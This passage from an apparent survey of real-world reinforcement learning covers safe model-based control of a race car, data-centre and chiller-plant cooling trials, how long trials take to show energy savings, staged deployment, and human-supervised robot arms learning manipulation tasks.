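For SBSRL, Vignola and colleagues first collected 25,000 transitions with a safe but mediocre policy, then let the agent learn for 75 episodes, with three seeds. It improved on the starting policy and kept the average cost within the budget. They also ran the same algorithm with the same starting data but applied the constraint only to the average of the models' cost predictions. That version had higher costs during training. Since nothing else differed, this is good evidence that checking every model made the car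 safer.

At 60 decisions a second, 25,000 transitions take about seven minutes of driving, although Wendl and colleagues report that their own set took roughly ten minutes of real time. The time for the 75 episodes depends on how long each run lasts.

| Length of one run | Decisions in 75 episodes | Driving time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 decisions (1.7 seconds) | 7,500 | 2 minutes |
| 300 decisions (5 seconds) | 22,500 | 6 minutes |
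| 1,000 decisions (17 seconds) | 75,000 | 21 minutes |

Even with the longest runs in the table, the warm-up and the online learning together take 100,000 decisions and less than half an hour of driving. The simplest Safety Gym robots trained on a hundred times as many decisions. With five-second runs, more than half of the data would come from the warm-up. If carrying the car back to the start takes 30 seconds each time, the resets would add 37 minutes and be the slowest part of the experiment.

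The speed owes a lot to the fast clock. At one decision every five minutes, 100,000 decisions take almost a year.

### The gap between the theorems and the car

The car stayed within its budget. The theorems that guarantee this for such algorithms don't apply to the car, so they don't explain the result.

They assume that the system's response belongs to a known family of smooth functions, with a known limit B on its RKHS norm, and that the noise is Gaussian. Wendl and colleagues also assume known Lipschitz constants for the system, the reward and the cost. Nobody could supply these constants for the quadrotor, and supplying them for the car is even harder because the unknown function has dozens of inputs instead of two.

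Gaussian processes (GPs) also become slow with so much data, because doubling the number of points takes about eight times as much computing. On the car, both algorithms therefore use an *ensemble*, several neural networks trained on the same data, and use the disagreement between their predictions as the measure of uncertainty. If all the networks make the same mistake, their predictions match and the agent underestimates its uncertainty. Vignola and colleagues state that their neural version is a heuristic and "does not inherit the GP theorems".

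The proof for SBSRL requires enough models that one of them almost certainly lies close to the real system everywhere, which is far more than the experiments used. If the state has 7 numbers and, for each one, a randomly drawn function has a 37% chance (a generous assumption) of staying as close to zero as the proof requires, then 99% confidence requires about 167,000 models when B = 1 and 6 billion when B = 2. Vignola and colleagues used 30 models in their Gaussian process tests and 5 networks on the car.

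SOOPER has a similar problem with its penalty λ, which the formula in the theorem makes very large. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a state of 7 numbers, one step with a model uncertainty equal to the noise would add a penalty of at least 361 times the highest possible cost of a step, even with β = 1. The discounted cost of an entire run cannot exceed 100 times the highest possible cost of a step. An agent that used this λ would therefore hand over to the fallback policy almost immediately and learn very slowly. In their cart-pole experiments, Wendl and colleagues found that raising λ kept the cost within the budget more reliably but reduced performance.

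Experiments have to fill this gap, and some are reassuring. In simulation, Wendl and colleagues disturbed the actions by up to 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1, with noise that breaks their Gaussian assumption. SOOPER still stayed within its budget on every task. Vignola and colleagues ran the neural version of SBSRL 25 times on each of five simulated tasks, using five different sets of starting models, and report that it remained safe in every episode. On the cart-pole, an ensemble of 5 networks was enough, and larger ensembles kept the cost further below the budget but earned slightly less reward.

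Vignola and colleagues compared three ways of drawing models on the Gaussian process tasks. On the pendulum, the method covered by their proof never violated the average-cost constraint. Neither did a method that needs less computation, which draws fresh randomness at every step and falls outside the proof. They used this method in their main experiments, so the evidence for safety on the car, like the quadrotor's 30 clean flights, comes from a modest number of trials on one machine.

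Even a theorem that did apply would limit only the expected cost of an episode, so an occasional hard crash would still be possible. For SOOPER, the limit is on the discounted cost. With a discount factor of 0.99, a crash after five seconds counts for only 5% as much as the same crash at the start, although the researchers measured the undiscounted cost in their experiments. The published cost curves for the car are averages over seeds. With three seeds and a budget of 15, one run with a cost of 45 and two with no cost would still average exactly 15.

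Both theorems also depend on resets. Every episode begins from a fresh starting state, so the agent doesn't have to recover from a bad position at the end of the last one. Vignola and colleagues call manual resets difficult to implement in practice, and both papers list learning without resets as future work.

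## A Google server floor after three hours of exploration

The race car made 60 decisions a second, so it could collect 100,000 in less than half an hour. At one decision every 30 seconds, the same number would take 35 days. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues, 2018) describes a program at Google that acted at this slower rate. It learned to cool a data centre's server floor from three hours of exploration, which is only 360 time steps.

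### Fans, valves and aisles

On the server floor, many dozens of air handling units cool the air with chilled water. Each unit has a fan that controls the airflow and a valve that controls how much water the unit uses. The units blow cold air into the aisles in front of the servers, and the servers release hot air into separate aisles behind them.

The operators have to control the temperature of the cold aisles and the difference in air pressure between the aisles. If the cold aisles get too warm, the servers may slow down or suffer damage. If the pressure difference doesn't keep cold air flowing over the servers, the servers' own fans must work harder. The floor is cheapest to run close to the upper limits on temperature and pressure, with as little fan power and water as possible.

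Before the experiment, each unit had its own hand-tuned PID controller, a standard feedback rule that reacts to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. The controllers regulated the air leaving each unit because the aisle temperature responds slowly and depends on several units. Since they worked independently, some units could end up nearly idle while others ran at full power, and another layer of software had to rebalance them. The learning program instead set all the fans and valves together.

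### A model small enough for three hours of data

The program predicted the next temperatures and pressures with a linear formula:

**x[t] = A₁x[t−1] + … + A₅x[t−5] + B₁u[t−1] + … + B₅u[t−5] + C·d[t−1]**

Here x is the temperatures and pressures, u is the fan speeds and valve openings, and d is the servers' power use and the temperature of the incoming water, neither of which the program could control. Each step lasts 30 seconds, so the five past steps cover two and a half minutes. The program had to learn the coefficients in A, B and C.

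Without further restrictions on the model, three hours of data would not have been enough. If the floor had 50 units (an illustrative number), each sensor reading could depend on 100 fans and valves at five past time steps. The controls alone would then need 500 coefficients per sensor, too many to determine from 360 time steps.

Lazic and colleagues used the floor plan to remove most of these coefficients, assuming that each reading depends directly only on nearby equipment. For example, the temperature of the air leaving a unit depends on that unit's own air temperatures, fan, valve and incoming water, which takes about 21 coefficients. They also used the same coefficients for units in equivalent positions, so that every unit's data helped to estimate them. With 50 interchangeable units, 360 time steps would give 18,000 records for those 21 coefficients, though the records would be partly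 redundant because neighbouring units share the same air.

### Exploring, then planning

The program began with a model that predicted no change at all. For three hours, it changed every fan and valve at random:

**next setting = present setting + random change, kept between a minimum and a maximum**

The researchers used historical data to identify a safe minimum and maximum. They also limited the size of each change, since abrupt changes can wear out the equipment. After every step, the program updated its coefficients to fit the new measurements.

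The program then switched from exploring to *model-predictive control*, the repeated planning method that the Indiana thermostat also used. Every 30 seconds it planned a sequence of settings for the whole floor, about 1,200 numbers. Each plan minimised a weighted sum of the squared deviations from the target temperatures and pressures and the squared amounts by which fan and valve settings exceeded their minimums. The program carried out only the first step of each plan, so an error in the model could affect only a short stretch of operation before it corrected the plan using new measurements.

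It also kept learning, but only from measurements that differed from its prediction by more than twice the usual error. Otherwise, data from long periods of steady running would have swamped the data from the exploration.

### Three hours against a week

To test whether the random exploration was worthwhile, Lazic and colleagues trained the same kind of model on three sets of data. The first came from the three hours of exploration. The second was a week of logs from the existing controllers, 56 times as much data. The third came from three hours of *greedy* control, in which the program always chose the settings that looked best under its current model. Each resulting controller then ran the floor for about a day.

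| Training data | Average cost near the targets | Average cost over all data |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours of random exploration | 110.2 | 115.9 |
| 1 week of logs | 117.9 | 116.6 |
| 3 hours of greedy control | 140.4 | 139.9 |

The cost is an index of fan power and water use. The middle column includes only the times and units at which temperature and pressure were close to their targets, because a controller can save energy by missing those targets. Lazic and colleagues divided these data into four groups by water temperature and server load, and the controller trained on exploration had the lowest cost in all four.

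Conditions still differed between the test days. The incoming water was above 20.5 °C in 75% of the greedy controller's matched data, compared with 38% of the exploration controller's. If all three controllers had faced the exploration controller's mix of the four groups, their average costs would have been about 110, 118 and 137. The mix therefore explains little of the difference in cost, although water temperatures could also vary within each group. A reviewer of *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* asked how much the difference in water temperature mattered.

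The controller trained on three hours of exploration did at least as well as the one trained on a week of logs. Its advantage over greedy control is large, at about 22%. Its 6.5% advantage over the controller trained on logs is less certain, since it almost disappears when all the data are included. Lazic and colleagues consider those unmatched averages misleading because the controller trained on logs missed its targets more often. Each controller was tested for only one day, so differences between days could also explain part of the 6.5%.

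### Why careful operation produces poor data

A simplified example shows how a week of data can contain so little information. Suppose each unit of server load warms an aisle by 0.1 degrees per step, and each unit of valve opening cools it by the same amount. A careful controller always matches the valve to the load, so the temperature never changes.

A model in which neither load nor valve affects the temperature fits these records perfectly, and so does one in which both effects are ten times too strong. Even a year of similar data would not show which model is correct. But if someone moves the valve at random, independently of the load, the temperature falls by 0.1 degrees for each extra unit of opening, and only the correct model fits. The mistake could be serious, because a planner using the no-effect model would close the valve to save water, and the temperature would rise.

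In Google's logs, the existing controllers kept the air leaving each unit at a fixed offset above the temperature of the incoming water, so a model could learn that offset without learning what the fans and valves did. Temperatures also varied so little that predicting no change was often accurate.

Greedy control covered a wider range of settings, but it chose each one from the measurements and the current model. If the model wrongly predicted that a low fan speed would overheat an aisle, the program would avoid low speeds and never collect the data that could correct the model. Lazic and colleagues note that this method can settle on the wrong model permanently. The Indiana thermostat, which also never explored, had similar trouble estimating the effect of sunshine.

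### What made it fast, and what could have gone wrong

The floor was unusually well suited to fast learning. Its response was close to linear in the range where it normally ran, its layout was known and regular, and past operation had shown which settings were safe. Its many units also explored in parallel, with no loss because their random changes didn't depend on one another's results.

However, no theorem guaranteed that the aisles would stay cool. The limits applied to the fans and valves, not to the temperatures they produced. A fan speed that was safe for one unit while its neighbours worked normally might have been unsafe if they had all slowed down together. Because the random changes to each unit were independent, a simultaneous slowdown was unlikely but possible. During planning, the program also treated high temperatures only as a penalty to weigh against fan power and water use.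 Lazic and colleagues describe the operation as safe, but they give no count of violations, and a reviewer asked whether they had monitored temperatures at critical points during exploration.

Three hours also cover only a small part of a year's weather and server loads. Lazic and colleagues say a long-running system might need to explore again when conditions are unusual or the equipment has changed, but they did not test this.

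The comparison with the existing controllers used a day of data from the program and a week from the controllers. With the same temperature rule and similar accuracy, the program averaged 116.7 on a cost index, against 142.2 for the existing controllers, though they were cheaper when the water was cool and the load low. The index exaggerates the saving in money because it squares the settings. In dollars, the program cost 6% less, or about 9% less when it controlled the aisle temperature directly.

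The larger benefit may be in setting up new floors. According to Lazic and colleagues, engineers typically need weeks to characterise a new floor and configure its cooling. The three hours don't include designing the model and choosing safe ranges, and a new floor has no historical data to base those ranges on. The researchers suggest starting with narrow ranges and widening them gradually, which would take longer than three hours.

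Lazic and colleagues call their method model-based reinforcement learning, but not everyone would. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count Google's data centre cooling as a confirmed case without a public primary source showing that the controller used reinforcement learning rather than predictive control, and relies instead on trials in commercial buildings. The program did learn from the results of its own actions, but nearly all of its deliberate trial and error took place in the first three hours.

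### Learning from logs alone

Seven years later, another team got good results without any exploration. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained policies entirely on logged data, an approach called *offline reinforcement learning*. They ran the policies in two server rooms that host a large video-sharing website at a commercial data centre in China.

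One room had about 180,000 records from 20 months, and the other had about 140,000 from 15 months, taken every five minutes. The larger set has 500 times as many time steps as Google's exploration. Both sets were recorded under the existing PID controllers, and the operators had seldom changed the target temperatures, so fan speeds and valve openings covered only a narrow range.

The operator first let the policy control four cooling units per room, then six, and finally all 10 or 11. Between January and December 2024, the policy ran for more than 2,000 hours and made about 24,000 decisions. Zhan and colleagues report savings of 14 to 21% and no violation of the 25 °C limit in the cold aisles.

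The percentages are the cooling units' electricity use divided by the servers'. This ratio fell from about 4.4% to 3.4% in one room and from 6.0% to 4.9% in the other, a saving of about 1% of the servers' electricity. The figures exclude the chillers and pumps that supply the cold water, although the pump speed and water temperature stayed stable when the policy took over.

The cleanest comparison comes from tests on five consecutive days in May. The PID controllers ran both rooms on the first two days. On the other three, the policy controlled four units in each room and saved 14 to 18%. The 21% figure compares a day in November with several hours in May, so the season may have contributed. In a longer test, the policy ran four units for 14 days, then the PID controllers ran them for another 14. The policy used less energy at every level of server load.

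The safety record is good but doesn't guarantee safety. If violations happened at random about once every four weeks, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 2,000 hours. Training penalized overheating through the reward, and Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that this may not ensure safety in unusual conditions. They also tested at only one commercial site, whose operator helped fund the research. According to their project page, they are building a start-up to develop such systems.

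### Why logs were enough this time

Google found that logs make poor training data, but its controller trained on a single week of logs still worked, though less accurately. Zhan and colleagues had more than a year of logs, with more variety in weather and server load, and they added several kinds of prior knowledge. These differences may explain why their result seems to contradict Google's.

Their model, like Google's, included the room's layout. A graph linked each sensor to its neighbours and to the cooling units that affect it, and a neural network learned how changes spread along these links. The graph made predictions more accurate, especially those several steps ahead.

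They also used *time-reversal symmetry*, the principle that the basic laws of physics stay the same if time runs backwards. Their model learned to predict each change in both directions. If the forward prediction is that a setting will cool an aisle by 0.2 degrees in five minutes, the backward prediction from the cooler state should be 0.2 degrees of warming. Training penalised any disagreement:

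**forward change + backward change = 0**

A real room can't unmix hot and cold air, so this is best understood as a consistency check on the model. Its advantage is that it needs no measurement of what an untried action would do. A model that has learned a real pattern is more likely to pass than one that has memorised its data. The policy was then trained to maximise

**λ · predicted reward − (distance from the logged action)² − disagreement between the two directions**

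where λ sets the weight of the reward. The second term keeps the policy close to what the old controllers did, where the logs are most reliable. The third discourages actions for which the forward and backward predictions conflict.

The agent could save a lot of energy while staying close to the old actions, because a fan's power use rises with the cube of its speed. Running a fan 7% slower cuts its power use by about 20%. Zhan and colleagues built this relationship into the reward, so the agent only had to learn how far it could slow the fans without overheating the aisles. It lowered the fan speeds and opened the water valves slightly.

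To test the method more freely, the researchers built a small installation with 22 servers and one cooling unit. Removing the symmetry terms made the policy less efficient at both low and high server loads. Two other algorithms used less energy in some tests but let the cold aisle get too warm. The logs for these experiments had more varied settings than those from the commercial rooms, so the results don't show how much the symmetry helped in those rooms.

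*Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* (2025) gives further evidence that building physics into a model can make up for limited data. Its model trained on five days of logs and predicted the next two with errors within 5%, compared with 7 to 9% for a model without physics. But a model that predicts ordinary days under the old controller well can still be wrong about the effects of a new one.

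Learning from logs suits an established data centre, which already has them. A new one would need 15 to 20 months to collect as many as Zhan and colleagues used, but a few hours of exploration could replace those logs if the operators know which settings are safe to try.

### Few results from real data centres

Such trials are still rare. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) reviewed 28 studies of methods for controlling cooling or computing work. Eighteen used only simulations or replayed records, two used a physical test installation or field trial, and three reported results from a production data centre. The other five were analytical or measurement studies. The production results include a system that moves computing jobs to hours with cleaner electricity, so not all of them concern cooling.

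The count is approximate because one person classified the studies from their abstracts. Ullah and colleagues give a 95% interval of 46 to 82% for the share of studies that relied only on simulation. They point out that companies publish too few of their results, so there may be more working systems than the literature shows.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, likewise describe the use of deep reinforcement learning in production data centres as at an early stage. Their 4.09% saving comes from a simulation calibrated to a real site. *LC-Opt* (2025) presents a simulated liquid-cooling system. The planned next steps are a small physical installation and then a stage in which the agent runs alongside a real data centre, before it controls any live equipment. Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) explains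 that the company chose a simulator because learning online could overheat equipment or interrupt service. Industrial trials are continuing, and Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres* reports one that was due to start in July 2026.

Operators have also become more cautious. Zhang and colleagues cite industry surveys in which the share of respondents who trusted AI to make operating decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024. They attribute the decline largely to concerns about new points of failure and decisions that operators can't explain.

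The published savings are hard to compare. In the cooling studies that Ullah and colleagues reviewed, deep reinforcement learning saved between 7 and 27%, but the studies measured different equipment against different existing controllers. Google saved 6 to 9% of the cost of fan power and water, while Zhan's team cut the ratio of the cooling units' electricity use to the servers' by 14 to 21%. Zhan's larger percentage therefore doesn't show that learning from logs works better than exploring, and neither team tested full versions of both methods on the same floor.

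## Two commercial chiller plants over three months

The savings that Zhan and colleagues measured did not include the chillers that supply the cold water. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials in 2021 in which an agent ran chillers at two commercial sites. DeepMind and Google carried out the project with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building control systems. One plant cooled several university buildings, and the other cooled a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

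### Twelve settings every five minutes

A chiller plant sends cold water to a building's air handlers, and the water comes back warm. The plant's chillers, which work like large refrigerators, move the heat into a second loop of water, and cooling towers outside release the heat into the air. At both sites, the existing controller followed rules that engineers had written from experience and physics. The rules determined which machines ran and the target temperature, flow or pressure for each.

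The agent took over most of these decisions. Every five minutes it read 50 measurements, which the researchers had picked from 176, and chose 12 settings, such as the temperature of each chiller and the number of pumps. Its reward was the negative of the plant's energy use over those five minutes.

Luo and colleagues named their algorithm BCOOLER. At each step it generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy the fixed limits on the equipment. Ten neural networks then predict what each combination would do over the next 15 minutes: how much energy the plant would use, and how high or low each of 24 constrained measurements would go. As on the race car, the disagreement between the networks serves as the measure of uncertainty. For a measurement with an upper limit, BCOOLER keeps a combination only if

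**predicted value + disagreement ≤ limit**

From the combinations that remain, it normally chooses the one with the lowest

**predicted energy + disagreement**

In 5% of its decisions it explores instead. It then picks at random, but favours combinations with a low value of

**predicted energy − disagreement**

The following example, with invented numbers, has a limit of 7.2 °C on the temperature of the cold water.

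| Combination | Predicted water temperature | Predicted power | Score when exploiting | Score when exploring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.8 ± 0.1 °C | 400 ± 5 kW | 405 | 395 |
| B | 7.0 ± 0.1 °C | 390 ± 25 kW | 415 | 365 |
| C | 7.1 ± 0.3 °C | 370 ± 10 kW | discarded | discarded |

BCOOLER discards C because the water might reach 7.4 °C, even though C would probably save the most. It normally runs A. When it explores, it will probably try B. If the new data shrink the uncertainty about B's power to 5 kW, B's ordinary score falls to 395 and B replaces A. BCOOLER also applies the constraint check when it explores. On a full day of control, about 14 decisions are exploratory.

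The check works only if the predictions are right, which no theorem guarantees. The researchers had considered penalizing each violation, but found it very hard to get specific prices from the building operators. A hard guarantee was impossible because the measurements also depend on things like the weather. Since the operators could accept a small amount of violation, the researchers settled for a filter and adjusted it by hand when necessary.

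### A deadline of a few weeks

The agent makes one decision every five minutes, or 288 a day. Luo and colleagues count roughly 10,000 training examples a month. They report that the facility manager expected the agent to perform at least as well as the existing controller within a few weeks. In three weeks of continuous control, the agent would make about 6,000 decisions, as many as the race car would make in 100 seconds.

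The researchers had no accurate simulator. They had several months of records, but the settings had barely varied under the old rules, so the records had the same weakness as Google's logs. Networks trained on the records predicted energy use well from the weather and the load, but their predictions hardly changed when the settings did.

To detect the problem, the researchers wrote tests based on engineering knowledge. For example, two chillers use more energy than one at a load of about 700 kW of heat, but less at 2,800 kW. The test for this relationship changed the number of chillers in a recorded situation and checked whether the predicted energy use changed in the right direction and by about the right amount. They collected a few dozen such relationships, and the average score across them became the main criterion for putting a new model into service.

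They then gave each group of predictions only the inputs that should matter to it. This sometimes increased the ordinary prediction error, but they accepted that because it made the predicted effects of the settings more realistic. The model still failed to learn some relationships, such as how the number of condenser water pumps affected energy use, so they trained it only on data from BCOOLER's own control and ignored about ten times as many records from the old rules.

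The researchers also removed the slowest decisions from the learning problem. A chiller may switch on or off at most once every two hours, so choosing how many to run requires looking much further ahead than 15 minutes, and they used a hand-written rule for that choice. The order in which the chillers start can change only every few weeks, and they left it out of the agent's control. The agent could learn from so little data partly because engineers had already made the decisions that would have taken longest to learn.

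### Alternating days

Each trial lasted three months. BCOOLER and the existing controller ran the plant on alternate days, so that both would face similar weather and demand. Luo and colleagues discarded the two hours after each handover, when the plant was still responding to the previous controller. They grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighting each group by the time the plant spent in it.

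BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. The engineers had tuned the existing rules before the trials, so the saving over an ordinary plant might be larger. Part of the saving came from running the cooling towers harder, which takes more fan power but supplies colder water, so the chillers use less power. The existing rules kept this water at one fixed temperature, whereas BCOOLER chose lower temperatures on average.

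Neither figure is an annual saving, because the trials took place between the warm and cool seasons and BCOOLER saved more when the weather was cool and the load low. On hot days with high demand, the machines run near their maximum, which leaves less to optimise. The figures count only the plant's energy use, not that of the fans inside the buildings.

Luo and colleagues plot results over time for one site, where the cumulative saving grew during the trial. They give three possible explanations: more data, software fixes during the trial, and autumn weather that left more room for savings. The trial can't separate these effects, so the growth can't be read simply as a learning curve.

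*Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) explains that alternating two treatments in equal blocks of time keeps them balanced, but the blocks can line up with daily or weekly cycles. Strictly alternating days largely avoids this problem, because each controller gets every weekday once a fortnight. One trial paused in August, which could have upset that balance.

### When no setting is allowed

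The agent had to respect 59 constraints on its settings and 24 on the measurements. Facility managers can usually tell whether a given situation is acceptable, but they had never had to write down every rule in advance. Some rules were complicated. For example, the limit on one temperature depended on six other quantities, some measured and some chosen by the manager.

Rules that are each sensible can be impossible to satisfy together. For example, one rule might require a chiller setpoint of 6 °C or lower while a clinic is open, and another might forbid changing the setpoint by more than half a degree at a time. If the setpoint is 8 °C when the clinic opens, no next setting satisfies both. At several steps, BCOOLER's filters did remove every candidate. More data would not have helped, because the rules themselves conflicted.

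The existing controller took over in that event, or if BCOOLER violated a constraint by more than a tolerable amount. Staff on either side could also switch the agent off at any time. The race car's SOOPER algorithm hands over while it still predicts that the fallback policy can stay within budget, whereas BCOOLER's automatic switch responded partly to violations that had already happened.

Too many constraints can also limit an agent's performance without stopping it from working. Luo and colleagues compared decisions and found that the existing controller sometimes took actions that the written rules forbade BCOOLER from taking, and that BCOOLER would have taken them too if allowed. They worked with Trane to identify the necessary constraints and relaxed some of the others.

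BCOOLER satisfied the constraints on measurements most of the time, about as often as the existing controller did. Some limits were set so tight that both controllers broke them until the engineers corrected the settings. In these trials, the agent was therefore about as safe as the system it replaced, which is what an operator most needs to know.

### A plant that changes while the agent learns

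Scale and dirt build up in a chiller's heat exchangers and lower its efficiency over months or years, until a cleaning suddenly restores it. Temperature sensors drift, and their readings jump when a technician recalibrates them. During the trials, engineers also made several changes to the software that turned the agent's choices into commands. After changes like these, old data no longer quite match the plant. Collecting new data takes weeks at a chiller plant, whereas a fast system can do it in an afternoon.

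BCOOLER could adapt to some of this because the researchers retrained its networks every day. In one case, a chiller's own sensor read about 1.1 °C higher than the main sensor on the supply pipe. The 7.2 °C limit applied to the main sensor, so BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 8.3 °C, which kept the main sensor at 7.2 °C and saved energy without breaking the limit. This works only while the error stays the same. If a technician corrected the chiller's sensor, the same setpoint would produce water at 8.3 °C until the agent or an operator reacted.

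### Proving a saving can take longer than learning it

Daily energy use varies for many reasons that have nothing to do with the controller. The *spread* is the standard deviation of daily energy use that remains after correction for weather and load, as a percentage of the average. If days are independent, a trial needs about

**days per controller = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (spread ÷ saving)²**

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the controllers are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the saving if it is real. Luo and colleagues don't publish the spread at their sites, so the two values below are illustrative.

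| True saving | Days per controller, spread of 20% | Days per controller, spread of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 38 | 10 |
| 9% | 78 | 20 |
| 5% | 251 | 63 |
| 2% | 1,568 | 392 |

Running two controllers on alternate days doubles the length of the trial, so detecting a 9% saving would take about five months with the larger spread and six weeks with the smaller one. A three-month trial gives each controller about 45 days, which is enough to detect a 9% saving if the spread is below about 15%. Luo and colleagues give no margin of error for their savings, so readers can't check whether their spread was that low.

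It is hard to show by the manager's deadline even that the agent performs about as well as the existing controller. Suppose the two are equally good, and the operator wants evidence that the agent uses at most 5% more energy. With a spread of 10% and the same error rates, a one-sided test takes 50 days per controller, or more than three months of alternating between them, so after three weeks the manager has to rely largely on judgement.

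Luo and colleagues describe eight remedies for the problems they met with BCOOLER, but they could not say which ones mattered. As the last row of the table shows, testing whether one remedy changed energy use by 2% would have meant running versions with and without it for more than two years in all, while the plant itself was changing. They report no such comparisons and call them infeasible within the trials. These tests are routine on a simulator, so researchers on slow live systems lose the means of finding out what works as well as speed of learning.

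Real days are not independent, because neighbouring days tend to have similar weather. This helps an alternating trial, since both controllers share the weather, but it hurts a comparison of one long period with another. The Indiana house had this problem, because Mulayim and colleagues tested a conventional predictive controller there in an earlier winter than the learning agent. Each controller provided 23 usable days. The agent's estimated saving was about 3 percentage points higher, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from 25 points in the agent's favour to 20 against it, so two months of operation did not show which controller was better.

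Choosing at random between the old and new control strategies, for example each day, can shorten the time needed to measure the new strategy's effect on energy use. *Demonstrating the reliability of randomized measurement and verification for switchable control retrofits* tested this method on two years of hourly data from 639 buildings, with a simulated change to the chilled water temperature. The method typically needed 36 weeks, compared with 104 for the conventional comparison of energy use before and after a change.

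Many trials are much shorter. *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* (2024) reviewed 12 earlier field studies, which reported savings of 2 to 50%. Only five had lasted more than two weeks. Some had compared the new controller with a simulation of the old one. Even the best building models often misjudge energy use by 15% or more, which is about as large as the savings being measured. The average saving was 15% in studies that controlled whole buildings and measured both controllers, and 36% in those that controlled only part of a building. Studies of part of a building can overestimate savings because a room that uses less heating can draw warmth from the rooms next to it, whose extra energy use the study doesn't count (*Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, 2026).

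### Handing over control in stages

An operator can introduce an agent in stages before giving it full control. *LC-Opt*, whose results so far come only from simulation, proposes four. Engineers first train the agent in simulation, where they also build safeguards that block dangerous actions, and then test it on a small physical rig. In the third stage, called *shadow mode*, the agent receives live measurements from a real data centre and its decisions are logged, while the existing controller keeps running the equipment. In the fourth, the agent controls a small, non-critical part of the plant under supervision.

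Recent projects show what can go wrong between these stages. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) discusses an agent that controlled the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt, making a decision every three minutes. Its designers had trained it on a detailed simulation calibrated with measurements. In a two-day check, the simulated energy totals were within 6% of the real ones. The agent ran the real network stably but performed much worse than it had in simulation. If the main storage tank became too hot or too cold, the old rules took over until its temperature was back within limits.

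Agents trained in simulation can also succeed. Mulayim and colleagues list a 30-day trial from 2025 in Dübendorf, Switzerland, in which such an agent cut heating energy by 26 to 32% without reducing comfort. The agent controlled one residential unit inside a larger building, so heat from neighbouring rooms may have contributed to the savings.

In *From Data to Valves*, Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) describe a hotel system that has reached shadow mode. Its agent recommends valve positions for air-conditioning units every five minutes. They trained the first version on a simulator built from the hotel's records, but later found that simulators built this way could get basic physics wrong. For 26 of 45 units at a second hotel, opening a valve to let in more cold water lowered the simulated energy use. They have since designed a version that learns each night from recorded operation, without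 a simulator.

The first version has been running in shadow mode on 104 units since September 2026. The log soon revealed problems that the records had hidden. The fans of the smaller units were off 23% of the time, whereas the training records had shown them as always on, and the agent's recommendations for these units jumped between extremes. Shadow mode can't reveal whether the agent saves energy, because the valves never move as it recommends. (An energy meter was also waiting for repair.)

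Ali and colleagues estimate how long a pilot with real control would have to last. Their method predicts how much energy the old controller would have used and allows for the similarity of neighbouring days, which reduces the information in a year of data to that of about 64 independent days. At 68% confidence, it would take about four weeks to measure a true saving of 10% to within 5 percentage points, and about four months to measure one of 5% to within 2.5 points. By the same formula, 95% confidence would take about 15 weeks for the larger saving and 14 months for the smaller one. By contrast, the part of the system that forecasts temperatures started with no training and made most of its improvement within a week of recorded data. The planned pilot will compare the agent and the old controller on alternate days, as the chiller trials did, and the old controller will take over automatically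 if the agent breaks its limits too often.

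## Robot arms that learn within hours while people supervise

The chiller and hotel agents decide only every few minutes, and their savings can take months to measure. A robot arm can make ten decisions a second, so it collects 32,000 of them in 53 minutes, which would take the chiller agent 111 days. Its results are also easy to check, for example by looking at whether a memory card is in its slot. At five seconds per attempt, 100 test runs take less than ten minutes, not counting the resets between them.

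Kostrikov, Smith and Levine had shown by 2022 that a four-legged robot could learn to walk in 20 minutes. Handling objects is harder to learn by trial and error because random movements almost never push a plug into a socket, so the agent gets almost no reward. The arms described here learn with help from people, simple rules, or a rough simulator. None has a proven guarantee like that of the race car's fallback policy.

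### How a person teaches the arm

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Robotics* in 2025) describes HIL-SERL, a system built at the University of California, Berkeley. The system learns each task separately. A typical task is inserting a memory card into a computer's motherboard.

An operator first steers the arm with a 3D mouse and records about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A neural network learns to distinguish success from failure in camera images, with 97% accuracy on this task. This success detector supplies the reward, which is positive when the card is in the slot and zero otherwise. Nobody has to write a formula for partial progress, but a detector that classifies a tilted card as seated would reward the wrong behaviour. The researchers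 collect extra examples when they notice such errors.

The operator then demonstrates the task 20 times, and the arm starts to practise. It receives images from two cameras on its wrist and measurements of its position, speed and contact forces. Each attempt lasts at most ten seconds.

HIL-SERL keeps its experience in two stores, one for human actions and one for everything that happens in training, and each policy update draws half its data from each. The learning algorithm is *off-policy*, meaning it can learn from actions chosen by a person or by an older version of the policy. It can therefore reuse the same ten seconds of practice many times.

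The operator watches and takes over when the arm gets stuck or approaches a position it could not recover from. These corrections go into both stores, while the arm's own actions go only into the second. Luo, Xu and colleagues found that brief, specific corrections work best. If the operator keeps steering the arm all the way to success early in training, the agent overestimates how good its earlier positions were, and learning can become unstable.

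Software also limits how hard the arm can push. A controller that runs 1,000 times a second pulls the arm toward its target position like a damped spring. A distant target would stretch the spring and produce a large force, so the controller caps the stretch at Δ, which gives

**largest force = k·Δ + 2·b·Δ·f**

where k is the stiffness, b the damping and f the control frequency. With an illustrative stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, a target 10 cm away would pull with 200 newtons, but a cap of 5 mm reduces this part of the force to 10. The cap works for any action the policy chooses, including the random ones at the beginning. It limits the force rather than the damage, since a small force in the wrong direction can still bend a pin.

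### One to six hours per task

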